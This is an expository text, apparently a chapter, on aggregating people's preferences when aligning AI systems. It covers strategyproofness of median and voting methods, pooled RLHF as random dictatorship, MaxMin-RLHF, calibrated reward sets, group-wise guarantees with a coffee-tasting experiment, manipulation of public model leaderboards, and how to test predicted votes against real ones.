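Suppose five people put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on need. The mean is 0.38 and the median is 0.3. If the last person reports 2.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.6, but the median stays at 0.3. Given the other four reports, that person can move the median only between 0.2 and 0.3. An honest report already puts it at 0.3, the value in that range closest to their true weight.

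The median resists lies about a single weight, but people care about decisions, which depend on several weights at once. Suppose three people must choose between a near recipient, with features (1, 0) for nearness and need, and a needy one, with features (0, 1):

| | Weight on nearness | Weight on need | Preferred recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.5 | near |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.1 | near |
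| Cara | 0.4 | 0.9 | needy |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 | needy |

Using the medians selects the needy recipient, although two of the three people prefer the near one. If Ana claims not to care about need, the median for need falls to 0.1 and she gets the recipient she wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the system can change the average value of any feature without affecting the others, so the achievable values fill a rectangular box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Only the signs matter, so the labelers in effect take a majority vote on each feature, and a lie about one feature can't change the result for another. The choice between the two recipients violates the assumption, because more nearness means less need. A chatbot might satisfy it for formality and humour,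 but not for brevity and completeness.

Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's answers.
2. Around each fit, mark out the range of weights that the answers leave plausible.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value under any median that can be formed from weights in those ranges.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

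Taking the lowest value stops the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because of an estimation error.

### How estimation error creates an incentive to lie

Under the box assumption, honesty would always be optimal if the method used everybody's exact reported weights, but it isn't always optimal when those weights are estimated. Suppose a labeler has a true weight of 0.1 on humour and answers 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of it. The labeler picks the funnier response 52.5% of the time on average, and the fitted weight has the wrong sign about 27% of the time. If the labeler answered as if the weight were 2, they would pick the funnier response 88% of the time, and the fitted weight would almost always have the right sign.

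This lie helps the labeler only slightly. If they have the deciding vote and humour can range from −1 to 1, each wrong sign leaves them 0.2 worse off, so avoiding these errors gains them about 0.05 on average. A labeler with a true weight of 1 would lose more from a wrong sign but almost never gets one, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

The general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

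gain from lying ≤ C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and κ measures how poorly the labeler's questions cover the feature values that different policies could produce. Quadrupling the number of answers per labeler halves the bound. The questions have to cover every possible policy, not only the best one, because a lie might steer the system towards any of them.

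With the food project's seven features and 100 answers per person, √(d/n) is 0.26. With a 4,000-dimensional embedding and 67 answers per person, it is almost 8, which is too large to guarantee anything if utilities lie between −1 and 1. The constant C can also be large, because it contains a factor that grows from about 5 to 150 as the largest possible utility rises from 1 to 5. This factor grows because people who almost always choose the same way reveal little about how strongly they feel.

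Estimation error has a larger effect on the welfare bound:

welfare loss ≤ C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the questions cover the best policy alone. The second part comes from estimation error, and it is multiplied by the number of labelers. To keep it constant when the number of labelers doubles, each of them must answer four times as many questions. The factor of k remains even when all labelers have identical preferences, so a tighter proof might remove it.

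The first part covers the difference between the median and the mean, which is supposed to shrink as labelers are added. It does shrink if the population is symmetric, but not if it is skewed. Suppose 60% of people put a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The mean is 0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many people answer, so the method pushes the feature down even though raising it would increase average utility. The pessimistic median therefore protects against strategic answers partly by ignoring how strongly people feel, which most hurts a minority with strong preferences.

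Other methods also limit the gain from misreporting without eliminating it. Mehestan, described earlier, caps how far one voter can move any score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats each group's utility as the probability that the system picks the group's top choice. Groups then have no reason to misreport their top choice, and the paper bounds what they can gain by misreporting the rest of their preferences.

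### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, restrict the decisions instead. They assume linear utilities and a system that only ever chooses between two options. They summarise everything the system does in a single list of numbers, its impact:

impact = average over queries of (feature difference between the options) × (chance of choosing the first − 1/2)

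A person's welfare, measured as the average gain per query over a coin toss, is the sum of their weight on each feature multiplied by the system's impact on that feature. Suppose a system faces two equally common queries. In one, the first recipient is better by 0.2 on nearness and worse by 0.8 on need. In the other, the first recipient is better by 0.6 on nearness and worse by 0.2 on need. A system that picks the second recipient in the first query and the first recipient in the second has an impact of 0.10 on nearness and 0.15 on need. Somebody who cares only about nearness therefore gains 0.10, and somebody who cares only about need gains 0.15.

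The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, called the impact space. The system with the highest average utility corresponds to the point of this shape farthest in the direction of people's average weights.

One strategyproof method is to settle each query by a vote. Each person's model votes for the option it ranks higher, and the rule can be majority vote or any other in which an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to win. Strength of preference doesn't count, so people gain nothing by exaggerating it. They also have no reason to lie about which option they prefer, because their welfare adds up across queries and reporting their true weights casts their best vote on every query.

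This avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because every query has only two options. The food charity ranks hundreds of recipients for each donation, so it can't use the result directly. If it combined pairwise votes into a ranking, a false vote on one pair could change which recipient came first, as in the Borda example. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the weights people report are known. When the method has to estimate them, people whose preferences are nearly balanced again have a small incentive to exaggerate.

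### Random dictatorship and pooled RLHF

A random dictatorship answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. It is a special case of voting by query, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. A developer can run one without keeping each person's model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match or come arbitrarily close to the welfare that a random dictatorship gives each person, because a model that chooses at random with the right probabilities has the same effect.

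Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons also comes close to this. If the training queries match those in use and the system chooses options with the fitted probabilities, the effect is the same as answering each query by picking a labeler at random and copying their choice. When labelers always pick the option they prefer, and each gives the same share of the answers on every query, this is a random dictatorship and therefore strategyproof. The equivalence doesn't hold if developers then train the system to always pick the higher-scoring option.

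Labelers who choose noisily can gain influence by exaggerating. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, someone who prefers an option by 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. By picking it every time, they increase its share of the answers. Few people would call this lying, since they do prefer the option. But the welfare guarantees in the previous section depend on inferring how strongly people feel from how often they pick each option, and labelers who always pick their preferred option remove that information.

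A random dictatorship can also lose a lot of welfare. Suppose one person in ten would gain 10 from an option and the other nine would each lose 1. The option raises total utility by 1, but a random dictatorship picks it only a tenth of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit, then measure the loss on four sets of real choices:

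| Choices about | Welfare lost by a random dictatorship | Average lead of the majority over the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food recipients | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The losses are measured as shares of the largest possible gain over deciding by coin toss. They are smaller when people agree more, because a randomly drawn person is then less likely to side with the minority. They are well below the worst case, but a food charity might not accept losing almost a third of the achievable gain to prevent lies that its stakeholders may never tell.

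These figures were calculated as if the fitted weights were people's true preferences. The individual models predicted 88% of unseen choices between kidney patients, 80% between food recipients and 75% between language model responses, but only 60% in trolley problems. Random errors in the models look like disagreement, so they may account for part of the 41.8%.

The random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the system with the highest average utility each left some language model annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for everyone. Doing so gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which lowers average welfare. But if the system protects people according to the harm they report, they have a reason to overstate it. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off person is a special case of setting a minimum,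 and the volunteer's lie against MaxMin-RLHF shows how someone can exploit it.

### Payments and learned rules

Developers can also use payments to encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes fine-tuning methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report imposes on others. It also describes peer prediction, which doesn't need a known right answer and pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match. That suits factual labels, but on questions about values it rewards people with minority views for giving the majority's answer.

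*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a system in which workers gain more influence or payment over time by reporting honestly than by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. For example, a charity would find it awkward to charge a volunteer for having an unusual opinion.

Another approach is to learn a rule from data and penalise it during training whenever a simulated participant can gain by lying. An and Du warn that the search for profitable lies can miss some, so a rule that seems strategyproof in training may fail when a participant finds a lie the search missed.

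### Manipulation without false answers

Strategyproofness protects only against manipulation by the people who answer. Whoever designs the system chooses the questions, the features and each person's weight, and can change the outcome through these choices even when everyone answers honestly. In the pessimistic median, for example, the person who writes the questions can affect how well they cover the possible policies, although labelers can't. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates power in whoever sets the weights, and point out that pooled RLHF already sets those weights through its choice of labelers.

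Public leaderboards of language models show how much outsiders can do. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. Because the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes on anonymous responses, it in effect ranks the models by Borda count. The researchers simulated three ways to promote a chosen model:

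| Method | How it works | Largest gain in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Vote for the chosen model, and against its rivals even when it isn't in the comparison | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enter up to ten copies of another model that loses to the chosen one but does well against its rivals | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Ask questions of a kind that the chosen model answers unusually well | 15 places |

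Adding copies and then choosing prompts moved one model up 45 places. The attacks used up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data. But many models gained two or three places from fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, and as few as 500 prompts had an effect. Hungarian prompts, for example, could lift one model from 33rd to 18th place.

Only strategic voting involves false answers. Strategic nomination exploits Borda count's sensitivity to near-duplicate options. With strategic prompting, every vote can be an honest judgement of the two responses, so a voting rule that made honest voting optimal would not prevent it.

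Strategic voters also have to know which models wrote the anonymous responses. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision by checking which model was most likely to have produced the text. For models available only through a company's interface, a simple comparison of texts identified the correct model about 40–50% of the time.

They ran these attacks on stored data, not on the live site. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so gaining two or three places there might take up to 100,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the test data.

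Each defence addresses only part of the problem. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest gain through nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Grouping similar prompts and weighting the groups equally limits strategic prompting, but someone has to choose the groups. Requiring voters to log in makes mass voting harder, though a coordinated group could still spread its votes across many accounts.

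### How strategically people behave

The clearest experiments on real people concern recommendations and games. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 750 participants used a purpose-built music player and were given different descriptions of how it learned their tastes. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and this half behaved differently from the rest, which suggests that participants were not simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

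Nearly half of the participants also said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore songs or videos they like, to avoid getting too many similar ones. This makes inferred preferences less reliable, even though these people aren't trying to outvote anyone, because the same click can mean different things depending on what people believe about the algorithm.

People also change their behaviour to shape an AI system that others will use. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200–300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants who believed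 they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money, and they continued to do so after learning that the training had ended.

Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what the model is for. The model would be wrong about which offers people would accept in everyday life, but their answers during training may be better evidence of how they want an AI system to behave than their ordinary choices are.

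Neither experiment tested annotators paid to compare chatbot responses. These annotators often have little personal stake in the result, and each one's answers are a tiny part of the data. Careless answers, or answers given without a genuine opinion, may be a larger problem among them than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes answers given without a genuine opinion.

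Filters for careless answers can also remove careful answers from users with unusual tastes. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) show users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimate how attentive each user is from how often they prefer the stronger model's response. If attentive users pick that response 70% of the time, someone who picks it 50% of the time appears to be guessing, but they could be answering carefully and have unusual tastes.

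Strategic answers are more likely in a system like the food charity's, where a few dozen people know each other and care about the results. The system's developers could test for them as Cen and colleagues did, by randomly assigning participants different descriptions of how their answers will be used. If the answers differ between the groups, the models are partly learning what people believe about the system.

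## Building a reward or policy that keeps disagreement

Even with honest answers and accurate estimates, developers have to decide what to train a language model towards. The usual target is one score per response, which has to favour some people over others when they disagree. Developers can choose whom it favours, train on several scores, have the model vary its answers at random, or give different people different answers. Giving different people different answers works best when developers can tell who wants what, but it can't settle a decision that applies to everyone.

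Gârbacea gives the example of annotators of whom 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer responses with caveats. Suppose there is also a compromise, a direct response with one short caveat, and people value the three as follows:

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Caveated | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

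The direct response wins both of its head-to-head votes by 60 to 40, and it has the highest Borda score and the highest average utility. If training is unconstrained, pooled RLHF, NLHF and a reward that measures average utility all produce a policy that always gives this response. The other 40% of people then get a response worth nothing to them.

### One reward for a chosen welfare function

Developers who have estimated people's utilities can combine them using a welfare function other than the average. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

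In the example with caveats, Nash welfare rules out always giving the direct response, because that leaves some people with zero utility. The policy that maximises Nash welfare gives the compromise eight times in nine and the direct response otherwise, for an average utility of 0.60 to the majority and 0.49 to the minority. Developers can't specify this mix with one score per response, because training on fixed scores always favours the highest-scoring response. They would have to keep each group's utility separate during training. They would also need more data than they would to maximise average utility, including linked answers from the same person and a meaningful zero point.

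How hard training pushes matters as much as the reward. With the usual penalty for drift, the best policy gives each response with a probability proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × exp(t × score)

where t is larger when the penalty is weaker. If two responses start out equally likely and people split 60–40, the fitted scores differ by ln(60/40), or 0.41. At t = 1 the trained model gives the majority's response 60% of the time, and at t = 10 it does so 98% of the time. Some methods therefore keep a single reward and limit how strongly training pursues it. But the setting that preserves a 60–40 split also makes the model give a response that 90% of people reject one time in ten.

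### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to maximise the lowest group average, minus the usual penalty for drift. This goal comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society does only as well as its worst-off member. In the example, the method picks the compromise, which gives each group 0.55, compared with 0.50 from a coin toss between the two favourites.

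Developers can also train on a weighted sum of the group rewards. *MPO* (2025) shows that protecting the worst-off group is the same as maximising a weighted sum under the least favourable weights. In the example, a weighted sum picks the direct response if its supporters have more than 55% of the weight, the caveated response if they have less than 45%, and the compromise in between. Protecting the worst-off group therefore treats the groups as roughly equal in size, and it would pick the same compromise if the minority were 4% of the population instead of 40%.

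This can greatly reduce average utility. Suppose 99% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0.2, while 1% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. The method picks B, which raises the smaller group's utility by 0.1 but lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.20.

The result also depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons can't determine. If the majority's fitted rewards were all 0.5 higher, the method would alternate between the compromise and the caveated response. A group can also gain by exaggerating how badly off it is, as the previous section showed.

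### Several rewards that match each split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared gap between those two numbers.

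In the example, two models preserve the disagreement. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the direct response first, the compromise second, and the caveated response third. The other has a weight of 0.4 and reverses that order. Developers can train a separate policy on each model. The system can show users answers from both policies, merge those answers into one, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

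The set can be small even if the population is large. If developers knew every annotator's reward and drew k of them at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards would reduce the typical error to 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt when every split is known.

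They therefore build the set one model at a time. They fit the first model to the share of annotators who preferred each response, fit the next to the remaining errors, and then readjust all the weights. This requires the vote shares, which many developers discard by keeping only the majority's choice, but no record of who gave which answer. The four datasets in the experiments averaged between 3.5 and 10 ratings per pair, though in one the ratings came from models instead of people.

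On these datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single reward that always picks the same side of a pair, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a single reward that picks the majority side has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, while a Bradley–Terry reward that assigns that side a 60% probability has none. The set's main advantage is that each of its models can be used to train a policy with a consistent point of view.

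Some of the models may reflect views that almost nobody shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme models without losing too much calibration, but the result is weak for divided populations. If the best possible reward disagrees with a random annotator on 25% of pairs, a cutoff at three times that rate removes only models that disagree with people at least 75% of the time. Even then, the proof does not rule out having to remove half of the total weight.

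A more serious problem is that different sets can match the same votes. In the example, this set also produces a 60–40 split on all three pairs:

| Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | direct | compromise | caveated |
| 0.4 | compromise | direct | caveated |
| 0.4 | caveated | direct | compromise |

A system that picks a model at random and gives the response that model ranks highest would now give the direct response 20% of the time, not 60%. It would give the compromise 40% of the time, although nobody ranks the compromise first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine how many people rank each response highest. To find out, developers would have to ask people to choose among three or more responses.

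### Probabilities in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tries to give each response as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data don't show that share, but they limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every comparison, so the share can't exceed the response's worst head-to-head result. The method makes each response's probability proportional to that limit:

probability of a response = (its worst head-to-head share) / (sum of the worst shares of all responses)

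With only the direct and caveated responses, this gives 60% and 40%. Adding the compromise makes the limits 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the probabilities become 43% for the direct response and 29% for each of the others. The compromise gets 29% even though it is nobody's favourite, because the data are also consistent with 40% of people ranking it first, as in the alternative set in the table above.

Every response is guaranteed at least a known fraction of its fair probability. Developers can calculate this fraction from their own data by dividing 1 by the sum of the limits. Here it is 1/1.4, or 71%, but it can be small when there are many responses. The paper proves that with M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M (10% for 20 responses) of its fair probability in every population.

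By falsely ranking the compromise last, the caveated response's supporters could raise its probability from 29% to 40%, the most the paper's bound on manipulation allows. They wouldn't benefit in this case, because losing the compromise would lower their utility from 0.44 to 0.40.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If a rule always picks the option that beats every other head to head, it must always give the direct response, so the caveated response appears 0% of the time instead of 40%. A setting in the method lets developers move gradually from proportionality to majority rule. In the paper's test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional version picked a film that people preferred to a random one 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its fair probability. RLHF and NLHF reached 78% and 77%, but they gave zero probability to some films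 that people ranked first.

The table compares these targets on the example. The row for calibrated rewards uses the two-model set that matches the real population.

| Target | Responses given | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | always direct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Best for the worst-off group | always the compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
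| Calibrated rewards, one picked at random | 60% direct, 40% caveated | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Proportional to support | 43% direct, 29% compromise, 29% caveated | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| A separate answer for each group | each group's favourite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answering at random keeps both kinds of response, but the 40% would be better off with the compromise every time. A mixture represents the population across many conversations, but each user often gets the answer somebody else wanted. This mismatch matters little for story ideas, where users may welcome variety, but much more for medical advice.

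These results depend on how good the compromise is. If it were worth more than 0.60 to everyone, it would also have the highest average utility. If it were worth less than 0.50, a coin toss between the two favourites would be better for the worst-off group.

### Different answers for different groups

Serving each group separately avoids the trade-off in the table, but groups overlap. Someone may be over 45, work from home and have children, and separate policies for those three groups might give that person three different answers. Training a separate policy for every combination would solve this, but K groups have up to 2^K combinations, and most would contain too few people to learn from.

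Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present an algorithm that handles overlapping groups with one comparison per user. Developers name the groups in advance, and the system must know each user's memberships during both training and use. The algorithm keeps one lottery over responses for each group, along with a weight for that group. Each training step works as follows:

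1. For the next user, average the lotteries of all the groups they belong to, using the groups' weights.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses.
3. Shift the lottery of each of the user's groups towards the response that won.
4. Raise a group's weight if its lottery did better in the comparison than the averaged one, and lower it if it did worse.

The final policy averages the policies from all the training steps. The guarantee covers every group at once: no single lottery is much more popular with a group's members than what the policy gives them. Measured as the share who prefer the rival lottery minus the share who prefer the policy, the rival's advantage in group k is at most

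8 · √(R · H / (T · pₖ)) + 8 · R · H / (T · pₖ)

Here T is the number of users and pₖ is the group's share of the population. R is the number of responses minus one if the algorithm draws one response in each pair from its current policy, or the total number of pairs if it draws pairs at random. H grows slowly with the number of groups, the number of users and the required confidence.

The bound depends mainly on T · pₖ, the expected number of users from the group. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, keeping the bound to 0.1 requires about 190,000 users from a group. If the group is 14% of the population, that takes about 1.4 million users in total, and if it is 1%, about 20 million. The number of groups matters much less, since a hundred times as many would only about double these numbers.

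If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantee also limits each group's loss of welfare. In the worst case, this limit equals the one NLHF achieves for the whole population, a factor of 2.53 at β = 5. The limit can't be lower in general, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

The limit is much better for groups whose members agree. Suppose the members' own favourites are worth 0.90 to them on average, and the best single lottery for the group is worth 0.85. With enough data and β = 5, the policy gives them at least 0.77, compared with 0.34 under the worst-case limit.

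Good results for every group don't guarantee good results overall, because people in several groups count more than once. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, where the first group contains types 1 and 2 and the second contains types 2 and 3. A policy that serves only type 2 well gives both groups half of the achievable welfare but gives the whole population only a third. Including the whole population as an additional group prevents this.

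#### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities, used them to simulate one comparison per person, and measured welfare for people left out of training. The analysis covered 3,369 people and six groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

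The table shows each policy's distortion for the group it served worst, measured against the best single lottery for that group:

| Policy | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| The new algorithm | 1.08 |
| The same algorithm without group memberships | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |

The worst-served group got roughly 93% of its achievable welfare from the new algorithm and 78% from NLHF. Picking a coffee at random also did better than NLHF on this measure. NLHF moved towards the coffees that were popular overall, which made older people, women and less expert drinkers worse off. For the whole population, the new algorithm and NLHF differed by only about 1%, so the benefit was mostly in how welfare was shared.

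The guarantee can't explain these results. With about 3,000 people in training, the bound on a rival lottery's advantage is 0.85 for the whole population and 2.6 for people aged 45 or over. The largest possible advantage is 1, so the first bound rules out little and the second rules out nothing. The main test also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and under that assumption welfare loss has no finite limit. The result was similar with noisier choices (β = 4), at 1.09 against 1.27.

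The design of the comparison also favours the new algorithm. Brodkey and colleagues had explored the data beforehand and chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the majority's. NLHF, unlike the new algorithm, was not given data on who belonged to which group. The experiment therefore shows that knowing people's groups helps, but not that this algorithm uses the information better than others would. Brodkey and colleagues found a similar advantage for answers to "Why is the sky blue?", at 1.07 against 1.36, but those ratings came from a language model playing 16 personas.

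Group robust preference optimisation also uses group labels, but it minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group whose preferences are hard to predict can then dominate training, while another group gets a much worse result than it could have had. Comparing each group with its own best lottery avoids this problem.

Real group memberships also predict preferences imperfectly. In the example with caveats, suppose the system knows only whether users are under or over 40, and the two groups are the same size. If 80% of the younger group and 40% of the older group want direct responses, the system gives younger users direct responses and older users caveated ones. Average utility rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the 20% of younger users who want caveats still never get them.

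### General preference models and few comparisons

NLHF and related methods often use a general preference model, which predicts which of two responses will be preferred instead of giving each response a score. It can represent majority cycles, which scores can't. But Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that it can also be easier to exploit.

The argument compares two models fitted to the same answers. Suppose n people compare each pair of K responses, and the true preferences do follow from a score for each response. The general model estimates the preference for each pair from that pair's n answers. The scoring model estimates each response's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, so it has far more data per estimate. The general model's bound on the largest error is greater by a factor that grows like √K.

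With 20 responses and 50 answers per pair, the bound on the largest error is about 30 percentage points for the general model and 11 for the scoring model, at 95% confidence. The largest error matters more than the average one because training selects for responses that the model overrates. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* is also vulnerable to such errors, because one badly estimated pair can determine a response's worst head-to-head share.

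This compares upper limits in a toy case, and Formenti and colleagues didn't measure how often either kind of model gets exploited. They also assume that scores describe the true preferences. If real majorities form a cycle, a scoring model will be wrong however much data it has. Practical preference models also share parameters across pairs, which lets them pool some information. The result is a reason to prefer scores when data are scarce and there is no sign of cycles.

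Developers can look for weak spots by training several preference models on separate data and checking where they disagree. The comparisons with the most disagreement are the ones most worth sending to people. When Formenti and colleagues did this with five models, the models' average prediction contradicted an AI judge on 24% of all comparisons, but on 41% of the tenth with the most disagreement.

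### Personalising or aggregating

Gârbacea argues that language models should learn each user's preferences instead of aggregating them. A model trained for an average user may suit no real person, and someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets answers that match none of them. Personalising can help such people without making anyone else worse off, as the last row of the earlier table shows. It also respects people's right to decide how they want an assistant to behave.

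Gârbacea accepts that personalisation carries risks, including filter bubbles, locked-in values and psychological manipulation, and proposes bounded personalisation, in which a model adapts to each user within safety limits that are the same for everyone. In their work on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues prefer a few distinct policies to one per user, partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce people's existing views.

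The small gains from personal models on PRISM showed that developers don't yet know individual users very well. This is a practical objection to inferring preferences, but many conflicts over style don't require inference. A user who wants caveats can say so in a setting, and that stated preference is better evidence than a prediction from six conversations.

The stronger objection is that a system's decisions can affect people other than its user. When the food charity's system sends a donation to one pantry, the shelter doesn't get it, whichever stakeholder's preferences the system follows. A self-driving car can't swerve to suit its passenger without affecting pedestrians. Some chatbot decisions also affect others, such as when a user asks for a misleading message to send to somebody else. The user may be delighted with the answer, but it affects the recipient too.

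Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. Shared decisions require some rule for combining preferences, so her argument is a reason to defend the chosen rule openly. The same applies to bounded personalisation, because somebody has to set the limits that every user shares, and people disagree about those limits too.

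One approach is to decide collectively which options are acceptable before choosing among them. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for this in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, with examples such as driving behaviour and the actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

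For the second reason, they propose a veto that grows with the size of the group. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and they all prefer the same other options to it, provided those make up more than 1 − s of all the options. If the three responses in the example were options for a shared decision, the 40% could block the direct one, because they prefer two-thirds of the options to it and need more than 60%. The 60% could block the caveated one, which leaves only the compromise. A minority of 30% couldn't block anything, because it would need to prefer more than 70% of the options, and two of the three is only 67%.

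A simple majority threshold would have allowed the direct response, so the veto protects substantial minorities. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it gives very small groups little power. To use the veto with inferred preferences, developers would also need to know which options each person finds unacceptable. Comparisons don't show this, since someone can prefer one option to another and object to both, so developers would have to ask directly.

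## Testing predicted votes against real ones

The standard set by Kahng and colleagues is that a system should reach the same result from predicted preferences as from true ones. Accuracy in predicting individual votes doesn't show whether a system meets this standard. The direct test is to hold the real vote on a sample of decisions and compare the two results.

### Running the real vote

The developer first draws decisions at random from those the system will face and keeps them out of training. The models predict each stakeholder's ballot, and the developer records the result before the stakeholders vote on the same options. The developer then counts the real ballots by the same rule as the predicted ones.

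Nobody can rank several hundred food recipients, so the real ballot has to be short. It could list the five recipients that the predicted vote ranks highest and five drawn at random from the rest, in case the models wrongly rejected a popular option. Borda scores depend on which options are listed, so the developer should recount the predicted ballots using only those ten recipients.

The food charity knows its stakeholders and needs predictions about new donations, so it only has to test on questions held out of training. A city that wants models to stand in for residents who never answered any questions must also test on people whose answers were held out. That task is harder, and Gudiño-Rosero found that predictions improved a collective estimate more when the models had some of a person's own choices than when they had only demographic facts.

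The relevant sample size is the number of decisions, however many people vote on each. A system that picks the right winner in three votes out of three could still be wrong up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Getting 30 out of 30 right lowers that limit to about 10%, and 300 out of 300 lowers it to 1%.

Real votes also vary because people change some of their answers between sessions. If a group votes twice on the same decisions and the winner differs in 4% of them, even a forecast that always picks the more likely winner would be wrong about 2% to 4% of single votes. When a forecast picks the wrong option, the developer should also record how much that option lost by in the real vote, since choosing an option that lost 51 to 49 is a smaller failure than choosing one that lost 70 to 30.

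### How individual and group errors come apart

In a vote between options A and B, the error in A's predicted share is

(B supporters predicted to choose A − A supporters predicted to choose B) / number of people

Accuracy depends on the sum of these two kinds of error, but the predicted result depends on their difference. In the earlier vote between X and Y, models that were wrong about only 5.5% of voters reversed a 55–45 majority, because nearly all the errors were about X's supporters. Inaccurate models can also predict the total correctly. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people prefer A, and the models are only 60% accurate. They make 400 errors, but if they are wrong about 200 people on each side, A's predicted total is still 520.

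In a test from *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted how 1,978 Americans had voted in 2016. Its estimate of the Democratic candidate's vote share was within 0.1 percentage points of the share they had reported, though it got about 330 individual votes wrong. It put the Democratic share about 9 points too low among men and about 9 points too high among women. The predictions would have misled anyone who used them to find out what men wanted or applied them to a group with a higher proportion of men.

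### Adding probabilities instead of votes

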